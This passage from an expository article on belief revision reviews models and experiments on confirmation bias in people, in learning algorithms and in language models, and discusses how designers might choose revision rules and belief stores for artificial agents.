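The first term covers agents that receive a false report first and never recover. The bracket covers those that become undecided again and start over. The solution is P = 7/52, or about 13%, and the other 87% of agents become certain of the truth. Permanent error is much more likely when the agent starts with a wrong opinion. Rabin and Schrag put the chance at nearly 80% for an agent that begins 60% confident in the wrong hypothesis, receives correct reports 55% of the time and misreads a third of contrary reports.

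Repetition doesn't reliably overcome this bias, even when every report is true. Suppose the agent starts out leaning the wrong way by the equivalent of one report, misreads 60% of contrary reports, and receives only true reports. It has a one-in-three chance of staying wrong forever. An agent with a threshold of 3 would correct its belief after three identical reports.

The difference arises because the agent misreads reports rather than just overlooking them. Rabin and Schrag expect the same qualitative results if the agent overlooks contrary reports with probability q, but the bound changes. Error can then become permanent only if the agent notices contrary reports less often than it receives reports that support its error, or a(1 − q) < 1 − a. So q must exceed 2 − 1/a, which is twice the earlier bound and about 0.57 when a is 0.7. If all reports are true, an agent that overlooks some but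 not all contrary reports always recovers.

Misreading also depends on the agent's current belief, whereas the printed threshold rule applies whatever the agent believes. An agent that changes its mind starts to misread evidence in the other direction. Rabin and Schrag show that the agent is overconfident on average but may be underconfident soon after changing its mind, because it misread some of the evidence for its new view while it held the old one.

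In extreme cases, an observer who knows about the bias should believe the opposite of what the agent believes. Let a = 0.75 and q = 0.95, and suppose that the agent has perceived four reports that the valve works and three that it is broken. The agent gives odds of 3 to 1 that the valve works. The three contrary reports are probably genuine, since the agent rarely registers a contrary report, but it may have misread most of the supporting ones. The observer should therefore put the probability that the valve works at 39%.

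### Evidence for misreading

An experiment by John Darley and Paget Gross, which Rabin and Schrag describe, supports the idea that people misread evidence. Seventy students judged the school abilities of a nine-year-old girl. Some learned that her parents had blue-collar jobs and saw a film of her in a poor neighborhood, and the others learned that her parents had white-collar jobs and saw her in a prosperous one. Half of each group then also watched her answer questions with mixed success. The students estimated her reading level as a school grade:

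| | Poor neighborhood | Prosperous neighborhood |
|---|---|---|
| Without the question film | 3.90 | 4.29 |
| With the question film | 3.71 | 4.67 |

The students who watched the girl answer questions all saw the same film, yet the gap was more than twice as large among them. A threshold or a protected core can't explain this, because an agent that refuses evidence keeps the belief it had. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) found a similar pattern in an online study where people read summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty. Participants' prior beliefs affected how they interpreted the summaries, and more than half moved further toward the view they already held.

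Other results can be explained by people merely overlooking evidence. Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed about 90 people blurred pictures that slowly came into focus. Fewer than a quarter of those who started with a severe blur identified the pictures, compared with over half of those who started with a slight blur, although both groups reached the same final sharpness. The first group had presumably formed wrong guesses that kept them from using the better evidence that followed. Rabin and Schrag point out that these viewers could have ignored the later evidence without taking it as support for their guesses.

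### How much people miss and how much they misread

People may learn slowly because they react too little to all evidence, whether or not it supports their beliefs, which economists call conservatism. Slow learning alone is therefore not a sign of confirmation bias. *How much do we learn?* (Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues, 2025) extended Rabin and Schrag's model to measure both tendencies. Participants behaved as if they missed 28% of all signals and misread 19% of the signals that contradicted their prior beliefs.

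The same researchers explain their method in an earlier working paper, *Signal perception and belief updating* (2017). They gave 157 students in Rotterdam a wheel with an unknown mixture of brown and yellow. In each of three rounds, one participant spun the wheel three times and announced the colors. Before the first round and after each one, everybody chose between bets. For example, they could bet €20 that brown covered less than a certain share of the wheel, or that a card drawn from four aces would be the ace of a particular suit. A participant who switched from the card to the wheel at a given share believed there was a 25% chance that brown covered less than that share. The researchers used several such choices to estimate each person's full probability distribution for brown's share of the wheel.

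Suppose that somebody expects mostly brown and then sees b brown and y yellow results. If the person misses each result with probability m and misreads contrary ones with probability q, their beliefs change on average as if they had seen

- (1 − m)(b + qy) brown results
- (1 − m)(1 − q)y yellow results

The total is (1 − m)(b + y), so how much firmer a person's beliefs become shows how many signals they missed, and the split between the colors shows how many they misread. With the 2025 estimates, someone who expects brown and sees one brown and two yellow signals reacts as if they had seen 1.0 brown and 1.2 yellow, which reduces the net evidence against brown from 1 signal to 0.2.

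The 2017 and 2025 papers give similar figures for misreading (17% and 19%) but very different figures for missed signals (65% and 28%). We should therefore put less trust in any single number for conservatism.

If people misread contrary signals at the estimated rate, q = 0.19, their errors can persist permanently under repeated signals only when those signals are correct less than 62% of the time. Conservatism doesn't affect this bound, because a person who misses both kinds of signal equally often learns more slowly but drifts in the same direction. The average may hide large differences between people. Somebody who misreads 40% of contrary signals could stay wrong forever even with signals that are 83% accurate.

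Such people may be common where the evidence is unclear. In an experiment on financial advice, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found that almost two thirds of participants made choices consistent with a model in which people with limited memory interpret unclear signals as confirming their current beliefs.

Researchers also have to separate confirmation bias from wishful thinking. In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011) studied how 656 students updated their beliefs about their own ability. The students changed their beliefs too little overall and reacted more to good news than to bad, but this pattern was weaker when their self-image was not at stake. *Belief updating*, which gave people sequences of signals about which of two states was true, found no difference in how people reacted to good and bad news when only money was at stake, though individuals varied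 widely. A wheel of two colors is therefore a good choice for measuring confirmation bias, since hardly anyone cares which color is the right answer.

### Learning more from outcomes that confirm a choice

Psychologists have also measured confirmation bias in repeated choices. In a typical task, a person chooses many times between two options, each of which pays a reward with a fixed but unknown probability. Researchers describe the person's estimate of each option's value by a simple rule:

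new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

A learner with a learning rate of 0.1 moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each outcome. To look for bias, researchers fit separate rates for good and bad surprises to a person's choices.

When people see only the outcome of the option they chose, they appear to learn more from good surprises than from bad ones. In 2017, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues also showed participants what the other option would have paid, and found that they learned more from bad surprises about that option. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, point out that optimism could explain only the first result, whereas confirmation bias can explain both, because good surprises about the chosen option and bad surprises about the other both suggest that the person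 chose well.

Lefebvre and colleagues then simulated such learners and found that the bias often earns them more. For example, a learner might face one option that pays 60% of the time and another that pays 40%, with a learning rate of 0.3 for confirming outcomes and 0.05 for the rest. As long as it keeps choosing the better option, its estimates average 90% and 10% in the long run. These estimates are badly wrong, but they help the learner because they favor the better option by a wide margin.

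That margin matters if choices are noisy. In one common model of noise, the learner picks the option with the lower estimate with probability 1/(1 + e^(g/T)), where g is the gap between the estimates and T measures the noise. With T = 0.2, a learner with accurate estimates picks the worse option 27% of the time, compared with less than 2% for the biased learner.

Over 1,024 choices with stable rewards, the biased learner earned 1.6% to 5.5% more than an unbiased learner that averaged all past outcomes, depending on the noise level. Without noise, the unbiased learner earned about 0.2% more. The biased learner's advantage also disappeared in the shortest sequences and when choices were nearly random.

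The same bias can keep a learner on the worse option. If the learner in our example settles on that option, its estimates average 80% for it and 20% for the better one, so it tries the better one only about 5% of the time. A run of surprising outcomes can still make it switch, because with a fixed learning rate its estimates keep responding to new outcomes. In Rabin and Schrag's model, by contrast, evidence accumulates, and a wrong belief that survives long enough becomes practically impossible to overturn.

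### An unbiased learner that looks biased

These experiments infer the bias from choices, and Godara (2025) argues in *Bias or Optimality?* that this inference is unsafe. Godara simulated unbiased learners that use Bayes' theorem, fitted the usual model to their choices, and found that the fitted learning rates showed confirmation bias.

Consider a learner that initially regards every reward probability as equally likely. After t outcomes with s rewards, its estimate is (s + 1)/(t + 2). If the next outcome is r, which is 1 for a reward and 0 otherwise, the estimate changes by

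(r − old estimate) / (t + 3)

This is the usual learning rule with a rate of 1/(t + 3) for both good and bad surprises. The rate falls from 1/3 at the first outcome to 1/12 at the tenth and 1/26 at the twenty-fourth, whereas researchers who fit the usual model assume that each rate stays constant.

The mistake arises because people rarely switch between options. An unbiased learner with a constant learning rate keeps switching because it reacts to each new outcome. Confirmation bias reduces switching by driving the two estimates apart. A falling rate also reduces it, because early luck separates the estimates and they then hardly move. If the model allows only constant rates, it can reproduce the rare switching only with unequal rates. Godara also cites a 2018 study by Kentaro Katahira, in which a tendency to repeat earlier choices was enough to produce a similar false sign of bias.

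Godara then compared the models on the data from Palminteri's experiment. The table gives averages per participant, where lower numbers are better:

| Model | Parameters | Misfit | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, falling rate | 1 | 9.48 | 22.13 |
| Unbiased, constant rate | 2 | 9.12 | 24.59 |
| Confirmation bias | 3 | 6.89 | 23.31 |
| All rates free | 5 | 6.14 | 28.17 |

The model with confirmation bias fits the choices better than the unbiased learner with a falling rate. It scores worse on the Bayesian information criterion only because that criterion adds about 3.2 points for each parameter. The Akaike criterion, another common score, adds 2, which would put the biased model ahead with 19.8 against 21.0 (lower is better). The data therefore can't show which model is better, and Godara doesn't conclude that people are unbiased. People may combine a falling rate with some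 bias, in which case earlier studies have overestimated the bias.

A better test would measure people's estimates directly. Godara proposes adding a third option at the end of the task. Suppose both original options pay 50% of the time. An unbiased learner ends up with estimates near 50% for both, while a learner with the rates in our earlier example ends up with about 86% for its favorite. If the new option pays 70%, the unbiased learner should prefer it and the biased learner should stay with the favorite.

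But the participant first has to learn what the new option pays, which could spoil the test. If the biased learner chooses the new option repeatedly during training, its estimate for that option will rise to about 93%, and it will prefer the new option too. The researchers could avoid this by telling participants the probability.

### Do people change as little as possible?

Under minimal revision and the anchored rules, people change their existing beliefs as little as possible. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, tested a version of this idea in three online studies. In a typical problem, participants accept a general rule, such as that worried people find it hard to concentrate, and a fact, such as that a certain person is worried. They then learn that this person has no trouble concentrating.

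In the first study, 62 people explained the conflict in their own words. In the second, 60 people received an explanation from a source described as trustworthy and said which statements they would keep, drop or alter. One such explanation was that people with good coping strategies can concentrate despite their worries. The third study also had 60 participants but replaced each general rule with four specific instances. Vasileiou and colleagues classified 83% of revisions in the first study as non-minimal, 86% in the second and 67% in the third.

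The first two figures provide little evidence about minimal revision. Vasileiou and colleagues counted giving up the rule as non-minimal and giving up the fact as minimal, reasoning that a rule contains more information. But dropping either one removes the conflict, and they acknowledge that standard theories of revision for lists of statements allow both.

A plausibility order also allows both. Suppose an agent's most plausible world is one where the person is worried and can't concentrate. If the agent learns that the person can concentrate and uses minimal revision, it moves to the most plausible world where this is true. The agent may find it more plausible that the person is worried but has good coping strategies than that the person isn't worried. It then gives up the rule, while still changing its order as little as possible.

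The third study used a better measure, the number of statements people changed. In the two simpler types of problem, one change was enough, but participants made 2.14 and 2.87 on average. In the hardest type, at most two were necessary, and they made 3.81. But the explanation may have justified the extra changes. Someone who learns that coping strategies protect people from distraction has reason to doubt all four instances of the rule, not just the one that failed. A single step of minimal revision can also change any number of statements, if the most plausible world that fits the new information differs from the old one in many ways.

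The researchers also designed the studies so that participants would accept the new information. The results therefore can't show whether people refuse unwelcome reports, as agents with a threshold or a protected core do.

These studies stopped after one conflict, so they didn't test the next step, where minimal revision differs from other methods. The pump-and-valve machine would provide a simple test. Researchers could tell people that most machines work completely, that a broken valve is the next most common condition, then a broken pump, and that both faults together are the rarest. Participants would then learn from one reliable inspection that the valve is broken, and from a second that the pump is broken. As we saw, an agent that uses minimal revision would then believe that the valve works. If hardly anyone gave this answer, minimal revision would be a poor model of how people handle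 a sequence of reliable reports.

### Why the threshold remains untested

Experiments on belief updating support the idea that people resist contrary evidence, but they haven't tested for the sudden change of mind that a threshold implies. The students with the wheel answered only after every three spins, so researchers couldn't have seen a jump at a particular spin. In the learning studies, researchers fitted models in which every outcome moves the estimate at least a little.

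Averages can hide sudden changes too. Suppose people's thresholds for changing their minds are spread evenly from one to four contrary reports. A quarter of them then switch after each report, so the average opinion moves in a straight line, as it would if everyone changed gradually. Researchers need each person's sequence of answers to distinguish the two cases.

Recovery is also an open question. Oeberst, Mischkowski and Imhoff (2025), in *Belief-Consistent Information Processing or Coherence-Based Reasoning*, note that most studies have measured either biased information processing or belief change, but not both. They expect a belief newly acquired in an experiment to lose its influence when the person meets clear evidence against it, but they know of no research that has tested this.

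### An experiment on repetition

To test the threshold model, researchers would have to vary how often people hear a report while keeping the amount of evidence the same. *Learning versus Unlearning* (Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis, 2021) used a similar approach for retractions. It compared people's responses to retractions of earlier information with their responses to equivalent new information, and found that they respond less to retractions.

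In the test of repetition, participants saw five machines, four with a working valve and one with a broken valve. The experimenter picked one at random, so participants should have started 80% confident that its valve worked. They then received evidence that the valve was broken, in one of four formats. A report has a strength of 4 to 1 if it is four times as likely when the valve is broken as when it works. The strengths multiplied to 16 to 1 in every format, so an unbiased participant should have ended up 80% confident that the valve was broken.

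The table shows what share of participants should finally find a broken valve more likely, if they all have a threshold of 3 or all misread 19% of contrary reports:

| Contrary evidence | No bias | Threshold of 3 | Misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report, 16 to 1 | 100% | 0% | 81% |
| Two identical reports, 4 to 1 each | 100% | 0% | 81% |
| Four identical reports, 2 to 1 each | 100% | 100% | 66% |
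| Four different reports, 2 to 1 each | 100% | 0% | 66% |

Splitting the evidence into many identical reports makes it more persuasive under the threshold model but less persuasive under the misreading model, where people have more chances to misread it. This difference would probably be larger in practice, since weak reports are easier to misread than strong ones. The last format could use four different signs of a broken valve, such as low pressure, a strange noise, a leak and a high temperature. This format matters because only exact repetitions count toward the threshold.

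Participants must be able to see that each repetition is a new test, because a second report that might be a copy of the first deserves less weight. Bolte and Fan (2022) found in *Motivated Mislearning* that people underestimate how likely identical signals are to come from the same source. Someone who made this mistake would look especially receptive to repetition even without a threshold.

One group of participants should state their belief after every report, so that researchers can look for jumps in individual answers. A second group should answer only at the end, because Qiao and Lagnado found that frequent questions can change the final judgment. A third group should receive evidence that agrees with what they already believe. People who miss signals in general would also react too little to this evidence, but people who misread only contrary reports would react normally.

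Honest testing would require many participants. When the valve is broken, a test with a strength of 2 to 1 is correct two thirds of the time, so four contrary reports in a row occur in only 20% of cases.

The researchers could then keep testing the broken valve for participants who still believed it worked. Anyone with a threshold would eventually change their mind, but anyone with a protected core never would. If the tests are correct two thirds of the time, people who misread fewer than a quarter of contrary reports would also eventually change their minds, but some who misread more would grow steadily more certain that the valve works.

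## Choosing revision rules for artificial agents

The designer of an artificial agent can choose its revision rule, whereas psychologists can only try to discover which rule people follow. The right choice depends on what evidence the agent will receive and which mistakes are acceptable.

### Matching the rule to the task

| Property of the task | Rule that fits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every report is true, but a decisive one may come only once | Conditioning or lexicographic revision, with no threshold | One false report can make conditioning delete the actual world |
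| Some reports are false, but later reports correct them | Lexicographic revision | The agent believes each false report until the correction arrives |
| Errors never stop, but reports fit the actual world more often than any other | A running score for each world | The agent learns slowly, and a single decisive report counts for little |
| The agent must answer before it has all the evidence | Ordinary revision, with a guess on request | The guess may be wrong |
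| There are few worlds, every report is true, and changes should be small | Minimal revision, starting with all worlds tied, if negations are observable | One false report can leave the agent undecided forever |
| Wrong beliefs must be reversible | Any rule that keeps all the worlds | The agent must keep track of worlds it considers implausible |

Some of these properties cannot be satisfied together. Suppose an agent that monitors the pump-and-valve machine hears once that the valve is broken, and from then on hears only that the pump works. The agent should keep believing the valve report forever if it was true, and reject it if it was false and nobody corrected it. The agent receives the same reports in both cases, so no rule can give the right answer in both. The designer has to find out something about the source or decide which error would be worse.

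An agent that uses lexicographic revision to reason about a machine with twenty parts doesn't have to store a new order of a million worlds after each report, because the latest report on which two worlds differ determines how they rank. If each report concerns one part, the agent needs only its prior order and the latest report about each part, which is at most twenty reports, listed by time of arrival. Minimal revision moves fewer worlds at each step, but it doesn't necessarily save memory, because the agent has to remember which worlds it has moved up.

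The designer also has to choose a prior. Baccini and colleagues point out that with lexicographic revision, the priors that work for true evidence also work when errors occur and are later corrected, provided that negations are observable. Under these conditions, a designer who chooses this rule doesn't need a different prior for sensors that sometimes fail.

### A login system and a silent computer

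One of Papadamos and Gierasimczuk's two examples of bias in artificial systems is a login system that locks an account after three failed password attempts. Until then, the system acts on the belief that the user is the account holder, although each wrong password is evidence against it. In their model, this belief has a stubbornness value of D = 3.

The threshold may give an intruder extra guesses. An intruder has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit code in three tries. Without the threshold, the system would lock out its owner after every typing mistake.

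Whether this is a bias depends on how common intruders and typing mistakes are. Suppose one login attempt in 1,000 comes from an intruder, owners mistype 5% of the time, and intruders almost always enter a wrong password. Each wrong password then multiplies the odds of an intruder by about 20. The odds in favor of the owner start at 999 to 1 and fall to about 50 to 1 after one wrong password and 2.5 to 1 after two. After the third, they are 8 to 1 in favor of an intruder. An unbiased agent that used Bayes' theorem would also change its mind at the third wrong password. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which is untrue if the owner has forgotten the password.

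The printed threshold rule would make a poor login system because its count never goes down. An owner who mistypes 5% of the time would reach the third mistake after 60 attempts on average, and from then on a single mistake would lock the account. A real system can restart the count after each correct password, but then an intruder can make two guesses, wait for the owner to log in, and make two more. If the owner logs in once a day, that allows 730 guesses a year, or 7% of all four-digit codes. The system must also treat every wrong password as the same observation. Otherwise, an intruder who never tries the same password twice would never reach the threshold.

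In the other example, computer A contacts computer B over a network, receives no answer within a set time, and concludes that B is dead. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk treat this as anchoring, because A decides based on one recent piece of information. They note that this behavior can be justified when time or memory is limited.

The silence is compatible with at least three worlds: B is dead, B is slow, or the network has lost a message. A concludes that B is dead as soon as the time runs out, and so risks treating a working computer as dead. Under anchored conditioning, A has deleted the other two worlds, so a late answer from B leaves it with none. Under anchored lexicographic or minimal revision, a late answer makes "B is slow" the most plausible world and corrects the mistake.

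Suppose B is dead on one occasion in 1,000, and a working B fails to answer in time on one occasion in 100. After one silence, the probability that B is dead is 9%, so committing to that belief immediately would be wrong ten times out of eleven. A second silence raises the probability to 91% if the causes of delay are independent. But if someone has cut the cable, a second attempt provides no new evidence. A designer can reduce the damage from a mistake by making A's first response reversible. For example, A could send new work to another computer but not delete B's files.

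### Which beliefs an agent can reach

An agent whose beliefs must be reversible needs more than a rule that keeps all the worlds. Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, argues that researchers have concentrated on what a rule must do at each step and neglected what it can do over many steps. He defines a set of abilities. A rule has an ability if, from any starting order of the relevant kind, some sequence of observations leads to the desired order. Lexicographic and minimal revision, which he calls natural revision, have exactly the same ones:

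| Ability | What some sequence of observations can do | Lexicographic and minimal revision |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable | Turn a complete tie into any order | yes |
| Correcting | Reverse the ranking of any two worlds | yes |
| Damascan | Reverse the whole order | yes |
| Equating | Make any two worlds equally plausible | no |
| Believer | Make any chosen set of worlds the top rank | no |
| Dogmatic | Put any chosen set on top and tie all other worlds below it | no |
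| Amnesic | Return to a complete tie | no |
| Plastic | Turn any order into any other, except a complete tie | no |

The negative results all arise because neither rule can merge two ranks, though both can split a group of tied worlds. Once an agent ranks w above t, it can later rank t above w, but it can never again consider them equally plausible.

This matters when an agent has to withdraw a belief without adopting the opposite one. Suppose an agent starts with all worlds tied, receives a sensor reading that the valve is broken, and then learns that the sensor was unplugged. It should become undecided about the valve again, but under either rule, no observation can bring that about. A report that the valve works would only replace one unsupported belief with another. The designer has to save the earlier order or give the agent an additional operation for withdrawing beliefs.

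Liberatore shows that a second revision rule can fill the gap. Full meet revision moves the most plausible worlds that fit the observation to the top and ties all the others. It can't produce every order on its own, but together with lexicographic revision it is plastic. For example, take an agent with the order w, t, s, r that should believe only that the pump works:

1. Full meet revision by {s} gives s, {w, t, r}.
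2. Lexicographic revision by {w, t} gives {w, t}, s, r.

The agent now has no opinion about the valve. The price is that it briefly believed, for no reason, that only the valve worked.

No rule that Liberatore examined can turn every order into every other. He also proved that a rule can't return an order to a complete tie if it satisfies the success postulate and leaves the order unchanged when the agent hears something trivially true.

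An agent can use a revision rule's abilities only if it receives the observations they require. Liberatore allows any set of worlds as an observation, so an agent using either lexicographic or minimal revision can reverse the order w, t, s, r by revising by {w}, {t}, {s} and {r} in turn. If the machine produces only reports about single parts, an agent using lexicographic revision can still reverse this order by learning that the valve is broken and then that the pump is broken. With minimal revision, as we saw, it can't even bring r to the top. Two rules with the same abilities can therefore perform very differently in a particular system. A designer should check which orders the agent will need to reach and whether the rule can produce them from the observations the agent will actually receive.

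Not every agent needs every ability. Liberatore points out that some orders make no sense in some applications, and that completely reversing beliefs is rarely useful.

### Biased agents in a group

A restriction that harms a single agent may help a group. Gabriel and O'Connor simulated networks of agents that choose between two options in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (2024). Option B pays off 50% of the time and option A 49.9%. In each round, every agent makes 1,000 trials of the option it currently considers better and shares the result with its neighbors. The agents record successes and failures for each option and update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem.

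The difference between the options is hard to detect. If one agent tries A and another tries B, B produces more successes only about 51% of the time. An unlucky run can therefore persuade everyone that A is better. The agents then stop trying B and never discover their mistake.

Gabriel and O'Connor add confirmation bias by letting agents reject their neighbors' results, but never their own. An agent calculates the probability λ of a neighbor's result given its current beliefs, and accepts the result with probability λ^t. With t = 0, it accepts everything. With t = 0.5, it has about a 22% chance of accepting a result it considered 5% likely.

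Across the values of t tested, more bias led more groups to agree on the better option. With t = 0.25 and a one-half chance of a link between any two agents, 75.7% of groups of four and 99.7% of groups of 25 did so. Biased agents influence each other less, so some keep testing B after a run of bad luck. However, bias always slowed agreement, sometimes dramatically, and brought little benefit when the problem was easy.

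Part of this benefit may come from less communication. With t = 0.25, an agent with no opinion, which considers every number of successes from 0 to 1,000 equally likely, would accept only 18% of its neighbors' results, even though it has no belief to protect. But Gabriel and O'Connor found the same pattern in a second version, where acceptance depends only on which option the result favors and how strongly the agent already prefers that option. An undecided agent in that version would accept about 84% of results, so indiscriminate rejection can't be the whole explanation.

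Stronger bias harms the group. In another version, agents discard every result whose probability falls below a fixed cutoff. Some groups then split permanently into supporters of A and supporters of B, and neither side accepts the other's evidence. A low cutoff sometimes helps slightly, but a high one leaves fewer agents with the right belief. The reason resembles the difference between a threshold and a protected core. Repetition eventually has an effect if agents sometimes accept unwelcome results, but it may never have one under a fixed cutoff.

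Designers of artificial agents usually have a better option than either kind of bias. Gabriel and O'Connor mention that funding bodies can keep scientists exploring different theories without making anyone stubborn. Similarly, a designer can assign some agents to test A and others to test B until the group has enough data, and let all of them accept every result.

### How language models revise over a sequence

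Many artificial agents now run on language models, whose designers don't choose a revision rule explicitly. Researchers have to infer from experiments how these models change their answers.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, studied mainly Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. They asked it 2,000 questions about which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then either withheld advice or told Gemma that another language model, which was fictitious and had a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had chosen the same latitude or the other one. Only half of the prompts showed Gemma its first answer.

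Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When advised to change, it did so 39.2% of the time with the first answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two older OpenAI models, also tended to keep a visible answer. This behavior resembles that of the anchored agent, which records its own guess and then treats it as evidence.

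The same model overreacted to criticism. With its first answer hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' theorem would justify, compared with 1.1 times for supporting advice. An ideal reasoner that chooses between two options should switch only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. The table compares this with the confidence below which Gemma switched more often than not:

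| Accuracy of the opposing adviser | Ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its advice should have had no effect. Gemma's switching rate fell steeply around these levels, but this isn't evidence for a stubbornness function, because such a function counts repetitions and Gemma received only one piece of advice per question.

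Longer interactions can change a model's views further. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same question before and after another task. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions, and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%. After reading texts of up to 80,000 words, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When GPT-5 searched for material itself, it changed 1.7%.

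After the debates, GPT-5 also made a different choice in 40.6% of tasks where the choice implied a position. When one model tried to persuade another, most changes in stated positions came early, while actions kept changing as the conversation got longer.

These questions mostly have no agreed answer, so a change in a model's beliefs isn't necessarily a mistake. The model may have been given a good argument. *BeliefShift*, a 2026 benchmark, includes tests of whether models can distinguish a reason to change their beliefs from conversational pressure.

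*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect some errors without knowing the right answer. If an agent updates by Bayes' theorem, nobody can predict from its current belief whether its next belief will be higher or lower, because an agent that expected to become more confident should already be more confident. Statisticians call this unpredictability the martingale property, and *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses it to define when a language model's belief is stable.

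He and colleagues fit a line to many pairs of beliefs:

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

M should be zero. If it is positive, beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which the researchers call entrenchment. With M = 0.1, a belief of 80% rises on average two percentage points more, or falls two points less, than a belief of 60%.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, controversial opinions and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. Another model read the tested models' written reasoning and estimated their beliefs at each step. M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions, and averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for opinions. In forecasting, predictions were less accurate in setups where M was further from zero.

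More recent work found the opposite error. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten rounds of simulated experiments. In each round, a model chose which combinations of ingredients to test and then saw the results. All five overreacted to the data, and their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as after later ones.

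Akke and colleagues also corrected a flaw in the measurement. Suppose a judge rates a belief of 60% as 70% by chance. The next rating will probably be lower, so the belief seems to have fallen although nothing changed. In a simulation of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, such errors made M appear to be −0.035, and the correction brought it close to zero. Because these errors lower M, they can't explain the positive values that He and colleagues found.

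The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. The models that became entrenched in their beliefs were mostly reasoning without new evidence, whereas those that overreacted received new data in every round. A single revision rule seems unlikely to describe both behaviors.

There is less evidence about order effects. He and colleagues cite studies from 2021 and 2023 in which language models were sensitive to the arrangement of examples in a prompt, but those models are far weaker than current ones.

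### What the theorems can still supply

A language model has no explicit plausibility order. Its answer can depend on the wording of a report, its own earlier answers and chance, whereas the result of a revision rule depends only on a set of worlds and the current order. We therefore can't infer from a theorem about lexicographic revision whether a language model will find the truth.

But the theory does provide tests with known right answers. A researcher could describe the pump-and-valve machine to a model, say that both parts usually work and that they don't change during the test, and then give it reports such as these:

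| Reports | Right answer | Error the test could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The valve is broken; the pump is broken | Neither works | Losing the first report, as minimal revision does |
| The valve is broken, once; the pump works, 1,000 times | Only the pump works | Forgetting evidence that came only once |
| The valve works; the pump is broken; corrections of both reports | Only the pump works | Keeping beliefs after a correction |
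| The pump works, many times | The pump works; the valve remains uncertain | Reading too much into a report |

The researcher should tell the model that all reports are reliable, except in the third test, where the prompt should say that corrections are reliable. The researcher could then vary the wording, the order of the reports and the amount of irrelevant text between them. Since the right answer stays the same, any change in the model's answer is an error, unlike a changed answer to a moral dilemma. Each test needs many runs because the model's answer may change by chance.

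Such tests can't show that a model identifies the truth in the limit, because identification in the limit allows any finite number of mistakes. They can measure how often it fails and how much evidence it needs. The martingale test can't replace them, because an agent that never changes its beliefs also scores zero, however wrong it is.

The theorems apply more directly if the designer gives the agent an explicit belief store. The language model translates each incoming text into an observation, and an ordinary program revises the plausibility order and returns the resulting beliefs. If the program uses lexicographic revision and the observations meet the theorems' conditions, the guarantees for that rule hold for the store.

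The translation is the weak point, because a model that turns "the pump works" into "the whole machine works" produces the narrowed reading that Papadamos and Gierasimczuk call framing. The program should therefore keep the original texts so that someone can correct a misreading and recalculate the order. It should also record sources, since one can't tell from a set of worlds whether two reports come from independent tests.

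The model also has to use the store. Akke and colleagues tested something similar by giving models a statistical tool that estimated which experiments were promising and how uncertain those estimates were. Without the tool, the models kept choosing experiments close to those already in the prompt, although they mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning. Instructing them to explore made no difference. With the tool, they sought out uncertain options more, closing about half the gap with the statistical methods.

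They explored about as much as one of those methods only when the researchers removed the past results from the prompt, leaving the tool as their only way to learn from the data. This changed their behavior but didn't clearly improve their results. If a belief store works the same way, the designer may have to keep the original reports out of the prompt so that the agent doesn't use them instead of the store.
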